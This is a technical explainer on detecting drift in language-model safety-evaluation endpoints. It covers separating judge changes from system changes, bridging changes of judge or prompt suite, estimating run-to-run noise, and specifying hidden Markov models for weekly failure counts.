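An e-process lets a tester look at the results at any time, but according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a conventional sequential design can have more power when the dates of the looks are known in advance. A tester with a strict weekly schedule might therefore do better with a conventional design, while an e-process suits a tester who checks whenever something looks wrong. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the endpoints themselves, using one fixed set of prompts.

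In the last step, the method gives one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor has raised an alarm, either before the main monitor or within a set number of items after it.
- **System:** the main monitor has raised an alarm, and the anchor monitor has not followed within that number of items.

The set number of items is called the guard window. It exists because the main monitor usually receives more data than the anchor monitor, so a stricter judge can trigger the main alarm first. A wider window delays a verdict of "system" but does not weaken the limit on false alarms from the anchors.

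### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two sets of human-rated answers, chatbot replies from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, and the tester had 200 anchors. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the other, the judge stayed the same but received stricter scoring instructions, and in half of these runs the product also got worse. The figures for the stricter instructions use a guard window of 300 items.

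| Change to the judge | Answers | Runs | "Judge" | "System" | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Chatbot replies | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New version | Summaries | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter instructions | Chatbot replies | 120 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter instructions | Summaries | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the more lenient judge on nearly every criterion, and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so, as Li acknowledges, this change was unlikely to produce a false "system" verdict. The alarm was also slow, coming a median of 498 items after the change. In two of the 60 runs it apparently came before the change, since the method scores 97% on the same data in Li's comparison with other detectors.

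The stricter instructions are the better test because they pushed the main monitor towards a false alarm. With a guard window of 50 items, the method attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot replies, but with a window of 300 it did so in only 10.

Of the 110 correct verdicts, 53 came from runs in which the product had also got worse. Li deliberately counts "judge" as correct in these runs because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A tester who took the verdict to mean the product was fine would have missed a real decline in all 53. The right response to a "judge" verdict is to recalibrate the judge and then rescore the recent answers.

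With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system, which is worse than a slow alarm. Li also tested an artificial judge change that lowered scores sharply, using 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, and a guard window of 50. On the chatbot replies, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors, one rescored every five items, it attributed the change to the judge in all 60.

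Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, which Li describes as standard industry practice. After every new score, this test compares the recent average with the starting one at the 5% level. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of chatbot replies and 67% of streams of summaries. The 5% error rate applies to a single comparison, and each stream allowed more than two hundred. The e-process raised a false alarm in 3% of streams of each kind.

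### What the anchors assume

The method assumes that the human labels remain the right standard. For example, if a company changes its policy on medical advice, a judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels, and the tester will need to relabel the anchors. The method also works best when a judge changes on all topics. Li pools the anchors from all topics, so if a judge became stricter only about code, the change could go unnoticed for a long time.

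The starting gap must also be accurate. In Li's experiments it was exact, because the simulation reused saved scores. A live judge may score the same answer differently on two calls, so the tester should have the judge score each anchor several times at the start. Otherwise a small error in the starting gap would look like a permanent change in the judge, and would set off the alarm in a long enough series.

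The most serious limitation is that the anchors cannot show how accurate the judge is on answers unlike them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model's answers became less accurate on another's, and *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that their error rates depend on the style of the answer. If an update makes the deployed model chattier, an unchanged judge might start to miss harmful answers it used to catch. The anchors' scores would stay the same, because neither the anchors nor the judge has changed. The tester therefore still needs people to label a fresh sample of answers from time to time to check whether the judge is still accurate.

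### Bridging a change of judge

The tester will eventually have to replace the judge, if only because its provider withdraws it, as OpenAI plans to do with the GPT-5 version that scored the delusion tests. A simple approach is to have both judges score the same answers and subtract the average difference from all later scores. For the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Sunkavalli calculated that calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays would remove the false 133-point drop on average, with a typical error of 7 points in any one case.

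An average difference can mislead, though, if the gap between the judges varies with what they score. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A tester who measured the difference while a model was behaving well would apply the wrong correction once the model got worse, which is when the correction matters. Another judge, Mistral Small 3.2, gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each, and no correction could recover the differences in quality among those proposals from their scores.

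Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 calls on anchors before adopting a new judge. The tester first checks whether the scores bunch together, and rejects the judge if they do. The tester then checks whether the two judges rank the answers differently, beyond the variation between two runs of the same judge. If they do, the tester should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge. A simple correction is enough only if the new judge passes both checks. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact values are provisional.

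Rescoring is often the best option. A tester who has saved a year of weekly answers has 10,400 of them, and scoring them all again would cost about $16 at the price Li reports for a strong judge. One judge would then have scored the whole series, so no correction would be needed. This works even if the old judge is no longer available.

### Bridging a change of prompts

New prompts are harder to handle, because the tester can't run them on a version of the model that no longer exists. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had an easier problem when it revised its task suite and moved to new testing software in January 2026, because it could re-estimate the results for 14 models on the new suite. A tester following a single endpoint usually has to run the old and new prompts side by side before dropping the old ones. The monitoring principles of the Global Climate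 Observing System (GCOS) similarly call for a suitable period of overlap between old and new observing systems.

Suppose the tester in the invented series runs both suites for four weeks while the endpoint is in state A. The old prompts produce 8, 7, 10 and 7 failures out of 200, and the new ones produce 13, 11, 14 and 10. That is 32 out of 800 (4%) against 48 out of 800 (6%), so the new suite appears harder by 2 percentage points. Without the overlap, the tester would see only a jump in the weekly count from about 8 to about 12 at the switch, halfway to the 16 expected in state B.

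However, four weeks is too short. The table compares this result with a hypothetical change of judge that produces the same totals. Both judges score the same 800 answers and disagree on 20 of them. The new judge alone marks 18 as failures, and the old judge alone marks the other 2.

| What changed | Old | New | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 32 of 800 | 48 of 800 | 2.0 points | −0.1 to 4.1 |
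| Judge, on the same answers | 32 of 800 | 48 of 800 | 2.0 points | 0.9 to 3.1 |

The true difference between the two prompt suites could be anything from zero to the full gap between the two states. The comparison of the judges is about twice as precise because both scored the same answers, so the randomness in the model's answers cancels out. To measure the difference between the suites as precisely, the tester would need to run each suite about four times on each date. The tester should also run both suites on the same dates, so that any change in the endpoint during the overlap affects both. If the old prompts ran for four weeks and the new ones for the next four, the tester couldn't separate a change in the model from a difference between the suites.

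Even a precise overlap in state A doesn't determine the failure rate the new suite would give in state B. State B's 8% would become 10% if the new prompts add 2 points to any failure rate, but 12% if they multiply it by 1.5. The four weeks of overlap fit both equally well. One solution is to run both suites on several pinned control models, some with low failure rates and some with high ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same principle, known as common-person linking. When the same models answer every set of items, their results put all the items on one scale.

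Habba, Itzhak and colleagues developed a more formal version in *Growing Pains*. It estimates the difficulty of new questions while holding the estimates for a set of old ones fixed. With 100 of these fixed questions per dataset, it predicted models' full scores to within 2 or 3 percentage points on average, but an error of that size is more than half the gap between state A and state B. The method also needed dozens of reference models, which few testers could run.

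## Estimating the noise in one reading

Even with the prompts, settings and judge held constant, the number of failures will vary from week to week. To fit a hidden Markov model, a tester needs to know how much the count varies while the served model stays the same, because that variation sets the width of the emission distribution. In the invented weekly suite, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.8 failures in state A. In a real suite, the standard deviation could be much lower or higher.

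Much of the recent work on error bars for language-model tests builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The score on question $i$ is $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one particular answer, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The average score over $n$ questions then has variance

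$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ comes from the choice of questions and $\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ from the sampling of answers. A safety suite scored by a judge has several more sources of variation, and measuring each one requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Does it affect week-to-week changes on a fixed suite? |
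|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | Collect several fresh answers to each prompt | Yes |
| Randomness in the judge | Rescore the same saved answers | Yes |
| Choice of judge | Have several judges score the same answers | Only if the judge changes |
| Choice of questions | Compare failure rates between questions | No |
| Paraphrases of one question | Compare variation within and between groups of paraphrases | No |
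| Shocks shared by a whole run | Repeat the whole suite at different times | Yes |

### Why a fixed suite can vary less than the binomial formula

If the tester reuses the same prompts every week, their difficulty is the same every week, so it drops out of any comparison between dates. Only the luck of the individual answers remains. Suppose prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, and the answers are independent. The count of failures $K$ then has variance

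$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The term $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the binomial variance, and the more the prompts differ in difficulty, the more must be subtracted from it. A prompt that always fails adds one failure to the count every week and no variation. If eight prompts always failed and the other 192 never did, the count would be exactly 8 every week. If instead 16 prompts failed half the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 8, but the standard deviation would be 2.0.

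*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a single number, $\delta$, to measure how much prompts differ in difficulty. $\delta$ is near 0 when all prompts have the same failure rate and near 1 when almost every prompt either always fails or never does. The variance between reruns of a fixed suite is, on average, $1-\delta$ times the binomial variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that success rates on individual questions closely matched a distribution with $\delta = 0.5$, which halves the variance. But Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and safety prompts could behave differently.

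The best evidence on safety prompts comes from Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to the model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one experiment and 150 times in another. The share of unsafe answers barely differed, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same failure rate, about 1,850 would have failed at least once in five runs, and practically all of them in 150. A beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) that matches the five-run figures has $\delta$ of about 0.63 and predicts about 1,450 failing prompts in 150 runs, reasonably close to the observed 1,554. With that $\delta$, the variance of a fixed suite would be little more than a third of the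 binomial value.

To estimate the variance for a suite, a tester can run it twice in a row, count the prompts whose verdicts differ, and halve that number. If all 200 prompts failed 4% of the time, about 15 verdicts would differ. If 16 prompts failed half the time and the rest always gave the same verdict, only about 8 would differ. One pair of runs gives a rough estimate, so the tester should average the estimates from several pairs.

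The correction can change whether a rise is statistically significant. Suppose the count rises from 8 one week to 16 the next. Under the binomial formula, the difference has a standard error of 4.7, so the rise is 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With half the variance, the standard error is 3.3 and the rise is 2.4 standard errors, which is above the threshold.

Paired comparison uses the same idea to compare scores from two different models, or from one endpoint before and after an update. The tester subtracts the scores prompt by prompt and calculates the standard error from the differences. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per question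 lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same prompts are probably hard for both versions of an endpoint, so pairing should work well for comparing them.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of answer sampling, because this changes the behaviour under test and can bias the score. A prompt that fails one time in ten at the normal setting might never fail at temperature zero. If an update raised its failure rate at the normal setting to three in ten, the tester might still see no failures, while users would see three times as many as before.

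### Paraphrases and the design effect

Safety suites often contain several wordings of the same request. Suppose the invented suite has about 33 questions with six paraphrases each. A model that complies with one wording is more likely to comply with the others, so the 200 prompts provide less information than 200 unrelated ones.

The loss follows from adding up variances. Let each score have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two scores in the same group of $m$ paraphrases have correlation $r$. The total for one group has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, so its variance is

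$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

Without the correlation, it would be $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of prompts by $D$ gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.3, $D$ is $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$, so 200 prompts give the same precision as 80 independent ones. The standard error of a 4% failure rate rises from 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

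A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without allowing for related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, allowing for related translations multiplied the standard error by 1.88. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between translations of the same problem. The multiplier was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

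Whether to apply the design effect depends on what the tester wants to claim. It applies in full to a level, such as "this model complies with 4% of harmful requests", because a different set of 33 questions could have given a different figure. It also applies when the tester compares readings from different questions, as with a rotating set. It does not apply to the noise in changes on a fixed suite, because paraphrases of a question share its difficulty, which is the same on both dates. A tester who widened the emission distribution by a factor of 2.5 to account for that shared difficulty would miss real drift.

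The design effect matters again if the tester wants to generalise from a change. Suppose an update makes the model start complying with all six wordings of one question about forging prescriptions. The count rises by six and the drift on those prompts is real, but the six changes are evidence about only one question. To judge whether the model has become worse on harmful requests in general, the tester should calculate the change for each prompt and group the changes by question. Miller gives a formula for this. The $r$ in the design effect is then the correlation between changes rather than between scores.

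### Shocks shared by a whole run

So far, we have assumed that the random errors in the answers are independent. But the requests in one run share a server, a time of day and a judging session, and anything that affects all of them shifts the whole reading. For example, a provider might split users between two variants of a model and send all of a tester's requests in one session to the same variant. If the split is constant, the resulting variation between sessions is noise, but averaging over prompts within a session doesn't reduce it.

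Serving conditions can affect answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and counted the different answers. The number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini, queried through an API, and 9% for a small Llama model on the researcher's own machine. These figures count any change of wording, most of which would not alter a safety verdict. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs. Neither result shows how much of the variation was common to a whole run, which is the quantity needed here.

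If shared shocks move the failure rate of a run up or down with standard deviation $\tau$, the variance of the count becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(K) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + n^2\tau^2$$

If $\tau$ is one percentage point, or two failures in 200, then in the suite with 16 prompts that fail half the time, the answers contribute a variance of 4 and the shocks another 4. The total of 8 is close to the binomial value of 7.7, so a binomial emission distribution would have about the right width, but only by coincidence. With 2,000 prompts of the same kind, the standard deviation of the failure rate due to answer sampling would fall to 0.3 points, while the standard deviation due to the shocks would stay at one point.

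Wang points out a way to check for such shocks. If answers vary independently, the variance of the totals from repeated runs should equal the sum of the variances measured question by question. If the totals vary more than that, answers within a run are varying together. The check needs many runs, because a variance estimated from a few totals is very imprecise. In a simulation Wang describes, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals was about 500 times as variable as the one from individual questions. A tester would need about 25 runs for an 80% chance of noticing that shocks have doubled the variance.

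If those runs all take place within one hour, they will miss a shock that lasts all day, but if they are spread over three months, they may include real drift. A reasonable compromise is to spread them over a week or two when the change record lists no changes, and to run the pinned control model alongside them. The control reveals shocks from the judge and the tester's software, but not from the provider's servers.

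Timing also affects how much a tester gains from repeated runs. In the example with a total variance of 8, averaging four runs from one session would reduce the answer-sampling variance from 4 to 1 but leave the shock variance at 4, for a total of 5. Averaging four runs from four different days would reduce the total to 2 if each day's shock is independent.

### The beta-binomial distribution

The beta-binomial distribution adds shared shocks to the binomial. For each run, nature first draws a failure rate from a beta distribution with average $p$, and every prompt in the run then fails at that rate. The variance of the count is

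$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

This is the design effect again, with the whole run as one group of $n$ prompts and $\rho$ as the correlation between any two of them. When $n$ is large, even a tiny correlation can noticeably increase the variance. For example, a shock of one percentage point in state A corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.0026 and raises the variance by half.

The simple rule from the invented series labels a week "bad" if it has 12 or more failures. The table applies this rule under three versions of the noise. The endpoint stays in state A all year and averages 8 failures a week.

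| Source of the noise | Standard deviation | Weeks wrongly labelled "bad" | False changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 2.0 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| Every prompt fails 4% of the time (binomial) | 2.8 | 10.7% | 9.8 |
| As in the binomial row, plus shared shocks of 1 point (beta-binomial) | 3.4 | 15.1% | 13.1 |

A beta-binomial with these parameters can't have a smaller variance than the binomial, because $\rho$ can't be negative. If scores on a fixed suite vary less than the binomial, the tester needs a model of the individual prompts or a distribution whose variance can be set separately.

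Much of the recent literature uses the beta-binomial for a different purpose. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and uses the binomial to model the number of successes in repeated attempts at that task. The beta distribution therefore describes differences between tasks, not between runs. Differences between tasks make the totals of a fixed suite vary less than a binomial would, while differences between runs make them vary more. A tester who used the spread between tasks as $\rho$ would make the emission distribution far too wide.

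### Levels need wider error bars than changes

Published estimates of evaluation noise mostly concern score levels, and they can be large. Messing reports that in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large.

The safety application used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models answered them, and three judges scored the 141 usable answers, following several versions of the scoring instructions. Messing then split the variance of the average score:

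| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of instructions | 12.4% |
| Repeating the same judge call | Under 0.5% |

Moving from one judge and one set of instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Adding two more versions of the instructions and running each combination eight times would cut it by only another 5%, and would require 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

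Messing kept the answers fixed and varied the judges, so the analysis couldn't detect variation from sampling the answers. This explains the apparent conflict with the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, where the model's own variability exceeded the judge's noise. In a weekly series with one unchanging judge, that judge's strictness is the same every week and largely cancels when weeks are compared. Messing's figures are a good reason to distrust a claim that a model fails on exactly 4% of requests, but they do not give the width of an emission distribution.

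Even if the judge never changes, its mistakes hide part of the drift. When Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human on 200 answers, it caught 76% of the answers that the human marked as failures. At that rate, a real rise in failures from 4% to 8% would look like a rise of about 3 points, even before counting false alarms.

Messing also warns that more data can make an interval less reliable. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one set of instructions contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. The interval kept narrowing around that judge's opinion, which differed from the average opinion of all the judges. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a similar problem with repeated attempts. When an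 analyst pools all attempts at 20 tasks as if they were independent, the standard error keeps shrinking with every attempt, although there are still only 20 tasks.

Messing therefore recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty, and Wang calls them incorrect for most tests. Both are right when the aim is to estimate a model's level of performance. But Wang makes an exception for people who care only about a specific set of questions, which includes a tester checking whether an endpoint has changed on a fixed suite. Intervals based on reruns suit that purpose, provided the reruns are far enough apart in time to include the shared shocks.

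### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates several of these sources of variation together. It helps most with prompts that have little data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's rate separately, combining its results with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which rates are likely. For rare failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a prompt with no failures in five runs gets an estimated failure rate of one in seven. Across 200 such prompts, that gives about 29 expected failures per run, even though the tester has seen none. A hierarchical model instead estimates the typical range of rates from all the prompts and pulls each prompt's estimate towards it, a method called partial pooling.

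The UK AI Security Institute has built a software package for such models. The accompanying paper, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), analyses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. The paper therefore uses a beta-binomial model in which each task has its own success rate.

One of their other examples is less convincing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and they describe the ordinary standard errors as much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals. But they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side. With this many questions, the two methods give nearly the same 95% intervals. The ordinary intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning,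 and the hierarchical model's are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%.

The case for hierarchical models is stronger when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with three simpler methods. One of these resamples whole groups of related items, and on an agent benchmark its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times more sensitive to the amount of data than the hierarchical model's. NIST, the US standards agency, found that similar models gave about the same average scores as simpler methods and estimated uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions.

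For a weekly drift series, the tester could write the chance that prompt $i$ fails in week $t$ as

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{it}) = \mu_{S_t} + a_i + u_t$$

The logit function converts a probability to a scale without limits at 0 and 1. The term $\mu_{S_t}$ depends on the hidden state, $a_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $u_t$ is the shock shared by that week's run. Variation in $a_i$ makes the readings vary less than the binomial formula predicts, while variation in $u_t$ makes them vary more. Leaving out $u_t$ therefore understates the noise, and the fitted model's probabilities for the endpoint's state will be too close to 0 or 1.

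## Specifying and fitting the hidden Markov model

Once a tester knows how noisy a reading is, they have to decide what the hidden states represent, how the endpoint can move between them, and what evidence to include besides the scores. These choices can matter more than the fitting algorithm, because a year of weekly readings contains too few changes to correct a poor choice.

### What a state represents

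Sometimes the modeller knows the states in advance. In one wildlife application that McClintock and colleagues describe, a marked animal is either alive or dead, and the observer only has to infer whether an unseen animal has died or escaped notice. A language model's behaviour has no predefined states, so the fitting procedure finds whichever states best describe the readings. These states may not correspond to anything the provider did.

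The simplest way to define a state in a drift series is as a level of behaviour on the suite, such as failing 4% of the prompts. Two versions of a model with the same failure rate then share a state. One version can also occupy two states, for example if its failure rate changes when the provider lowers the default reasoning effort. The examples here use two states, although a real series may need more.

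*How to build your latent Markov model* (Mews, Koslik and Langrock, 2024) advises modellers to ask whether the hidden quantity jumps between distinct levels or changes gradually. Updates, bugs and new settings mostly cause jumps, though a rollout can take days. A tester who expects gradual drift can use a state-space model, in which the hidden state is a number that moves a little each week. Mews and colleagues fit such models by dividing the range of possible values into many narrow intervals and treating each interval as a state, so the algorithms below still work.

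### Whether an old state can return

In the invented weekly series, the endpoint can move from state A to state B and back again. A no-return model instead allows it only to stay where it is or to move on to a new state. With three states, the transition matrix is

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a & a & 0 \\ 0 & 1-b & b \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros below the diagonal prevent the endpoint from returning to an earlier state, and the zero in the top right corner prevents it from skipping a state. Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* shows that this restriction exactly reproduces a change-point model, which divides a series into stretches, each with its own level.

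A no-return model with $N$ states has only $N-1$ transition probabilities to estimate, compared with $N(N-1)$ for an unrestricted model. With four states, that is 3 instead of 12. But a no-return model needs a new state for every change, and each state's failure rate has to be estimated from a single stretch of data. If an endpoint has three periods of high failure lasting three weeks each, a model that allows returns can estimate one failure rate from all nine weeks, while a no-return model must estimate three separate rates, each from three weeks of data.

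The right choice depends on what usually changes the endpoint. Anthropic reversed all three changes behind the coding-tool complaints of spring 2026, so a model that allows returns to earlier states would suit faults and settings. A provider is less likely to undo new training, such as OpenAI's October 2025 update to its chat model. The tester can combine the two ideas by giving each trained version a normal state and a faulty one. The endpoint can then move back and forth between a version's two states, but can't return to an earlier version.

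A tester may want to check whether the readings support a no-return rule by testing whether a transition probability is zero. Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni (2010), in *An overview of latent Markov models for longitudinal categorical data*, warn that the usual significance threshold is wrong for this test because zero is at the edge of the possible range.

With a constant transition probability, the length of a stay in one state follows a geometric distribution. If the chance of leaving is 2% a week, the average stay is 50 weeks, but the most likely length is one week. When this pattern is unrealistic, McClintock and colleagues suggest a semi-Markov model, which allows any distribution of stay lengths. If the pattern fails because updates follow a regular schedule and the tester knows the dates, there is a simpler remedy.

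### Using announced updates

The tester can let the transition probability rise in weeks when the change record lists an update. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the record lists an update between the tests in weeks $t-1$ and $t$, and 0 otherwise. The chance of moving from state A to state B is then

$$\mathrm{logit}(\gamma_{AB,t}) = a + b\,z_t$$

For example, $a = -3.89$ and $b = 3.04$ give a 2% chance of a switch in an ordinary week and a 30% chance in a week with an update. The 30% is also invented. The chance in an ordinary week must be above zero, because providers don't announce every change. If the record only shows that an update happened sometime in a three-week period, the tester can give each week an 11% chance of a switch, which makes the chance over the whole period about 30%.

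The indicator can have a large effect on the inferred state. If the endpoint was certainly in state A last week, a reading of 15 failures raises the probability of state B to 0.20 in an ordinary week (calculated below) and to 0.84 in a week with an update.

A dated event belongs in the transition probabilities only if it can change the hidden state. Helske (2025), in *Feedback-augmented Non-homogeneous Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Causal Inference*, distinguishes variables that affect the hidden state from variables that affect only the observations, and allows some to affect both. An update to the served model can change the endpoint's state. A new judge can change only the readings that each state produces, so it belongs in the emission distribution. In Helske's application, the hidden state was a workplace's culture around fathers taking leave, and a 2013 reform of parental leave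 in Finland affected both the state and the observations. After the reform, workplaces became more likely to stay in their current state, and the use of leave reserved for fathers rose in every state.

If the tester uses the change record in this way and the fitted model places a switch in the week of an announced update, the match is no longer independent support for the switch, because the record helped to produce it. A tester who wants that check should first fit the model without the indicator and compare the switches it finds with the record. A second fit, with the indicator, can then provide the best estimate of what happened.

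### Joining several suites

A tester who runs several suites can combine them in one emission distribution. If suite $j$ gives reading $x_{tj}$ in week $t$, the simplest version multiplies the probabilities:

$$f(x_t \mid S_t = i) = \prod_j f_j(x_{tj} \mid S_t = i)$$

Each state then has a failure rate for each suite. These rates need not rise or fall together. For example, state B might have more harmful compliance than state A but fewer refusals of innocent requests. If a suite did not run in a given week, the tester leaves out that suite's factor for that week.

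Adding a second suite can improve the estimate considerably. Suppose one week's results from the harmful-request suite favour state B by 12.5 to 1, and results from a second suite favour it by 3 to 1. Together they favour it by about 37 to 1, which raises the probability of state B from 2% to 43%, compared with 20% from the first suite alone. But multiplying the two ratios assumes that, within a given state, the suites' errors are unrelated. If both suites share a server and a judge, one bad session can push up both readings, and multiplying then counts the same evidence twice. The tester can add a shock term that both suites share, or use a joint distribution that allows for the correlation.

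A single state for all suites also assumes that their failure rates change at the same time. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved its model's answers to users showing signs of delusion but barely changed those about extremism. A profile can describe this by giving both states the same failure rate for extremism. But if each of three suites can change on its own, there are eight combinations of states and 56 possible transitions between them. Giving each suite its own independent hidden state reduces the number of transition probabilities to six, but then evidence from one suite can't help detect a change in another.

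*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses separate hidden states for reasoning and coding tasks. It models changes during a single long conversation, not over months, but the trade-off is the same. The paper notes that a model can have both shared and separate states but then needs more data. For a weekly safety series, one shared state is a reasonable start if the suites measure closely related behaviour.

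### Priors on the rate of change

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for the transition probabilities. The usual choice for each row of the transition matrix is a Dirichlet distribution, which reduces to a beta distribution when there are two states. Its parameters act as counts of imaginary earlier observations. A prior of one switch and 49 stays has a mean of 2% a week, close to the rate that Chauvin and colleagues found for suspected endpoint changes. This prior is suitably vague, with 95% of its probability between 0.05% and 7.3%.

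The choice of prior matters most for a state that the endpoint rarely visits. Suppose the endpoint spends three weeks in state B and then recovers, so the tester has seen two stays and one switch. A flat prior, equivalent to one imaginary switch and one imaginary stay, gives an estimated recovery rate of 2 in 5, or 40% a week. The prior with 49 stays gives 2 in 53, or 3.8%. The first estimate implies that periods in state B last two or three weeks on average, while the second implies about half a year.

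The rate of decline and the rate of recovery should therefore have separate priors. Anthropic's three coding-tool changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, an average of two and a half weeks, which implies a recovery rate of about 40% a week. Three faults at one company are limited evidence, and faults that nobody noticed may last longer. Even so, the 2% recovery rate in the invented series, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, is probably too low for faults like these three.

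*EM versus Markov chain Monte Carlo for Estimation of Hidden Markov Models* (Rydén, 2008) used flat Dirichlet priors without difficulty, but on a simulated series of 1,000 readings with frequent switches. A tester with 52 readings should try at least two reasonable priors and report how much the answer changes.

### Pooling across endpoints

With a switching rate of 2% a week, a year of readings has about one switch on average. An endpoint that starts in state A has a 36% chance of staying there all year, in which case the series contains no information about the failure rate in state B or about recovery. Following 20 similar endpoints for a year would give about 20 switches.

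Much of the research on these models draws on many series at once. Helske simulated 1,000 series of 50 observations each, for example, and Bartolucci and colleagues write their equations for a whole group of subjects. A tester with several endpoints can pool them in the same way, but has to decide how similar they are. Complete pooling assumes that every endpoint has the same switching rate. That is implausible, since the log-probability study found far more suspected changes at Fireworks than at OpenAI. Partial pooling gives each endpoint its own rate but draws the rates from a common distribution:

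$$\mathrm{logit}(\gamma_{AB}^{(e)}) \sim \mathcal{N}(m, s^2)$$

Here $e$ labels the endpoint, $m$ is the typical rate on the logit scale and $s$ measures how much endpoints differ.

The tester can also pool failure rates. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues draw the success rates for all types of task and all hidden states within a domain from one beta distribution, with an average $\mu$ and a concentration $\nu$ that controls how strongly the estimates move towards the average. In a drift series, strong pooling across states can make real drift look smaller, because it moves the estimates for A and B towards each other.

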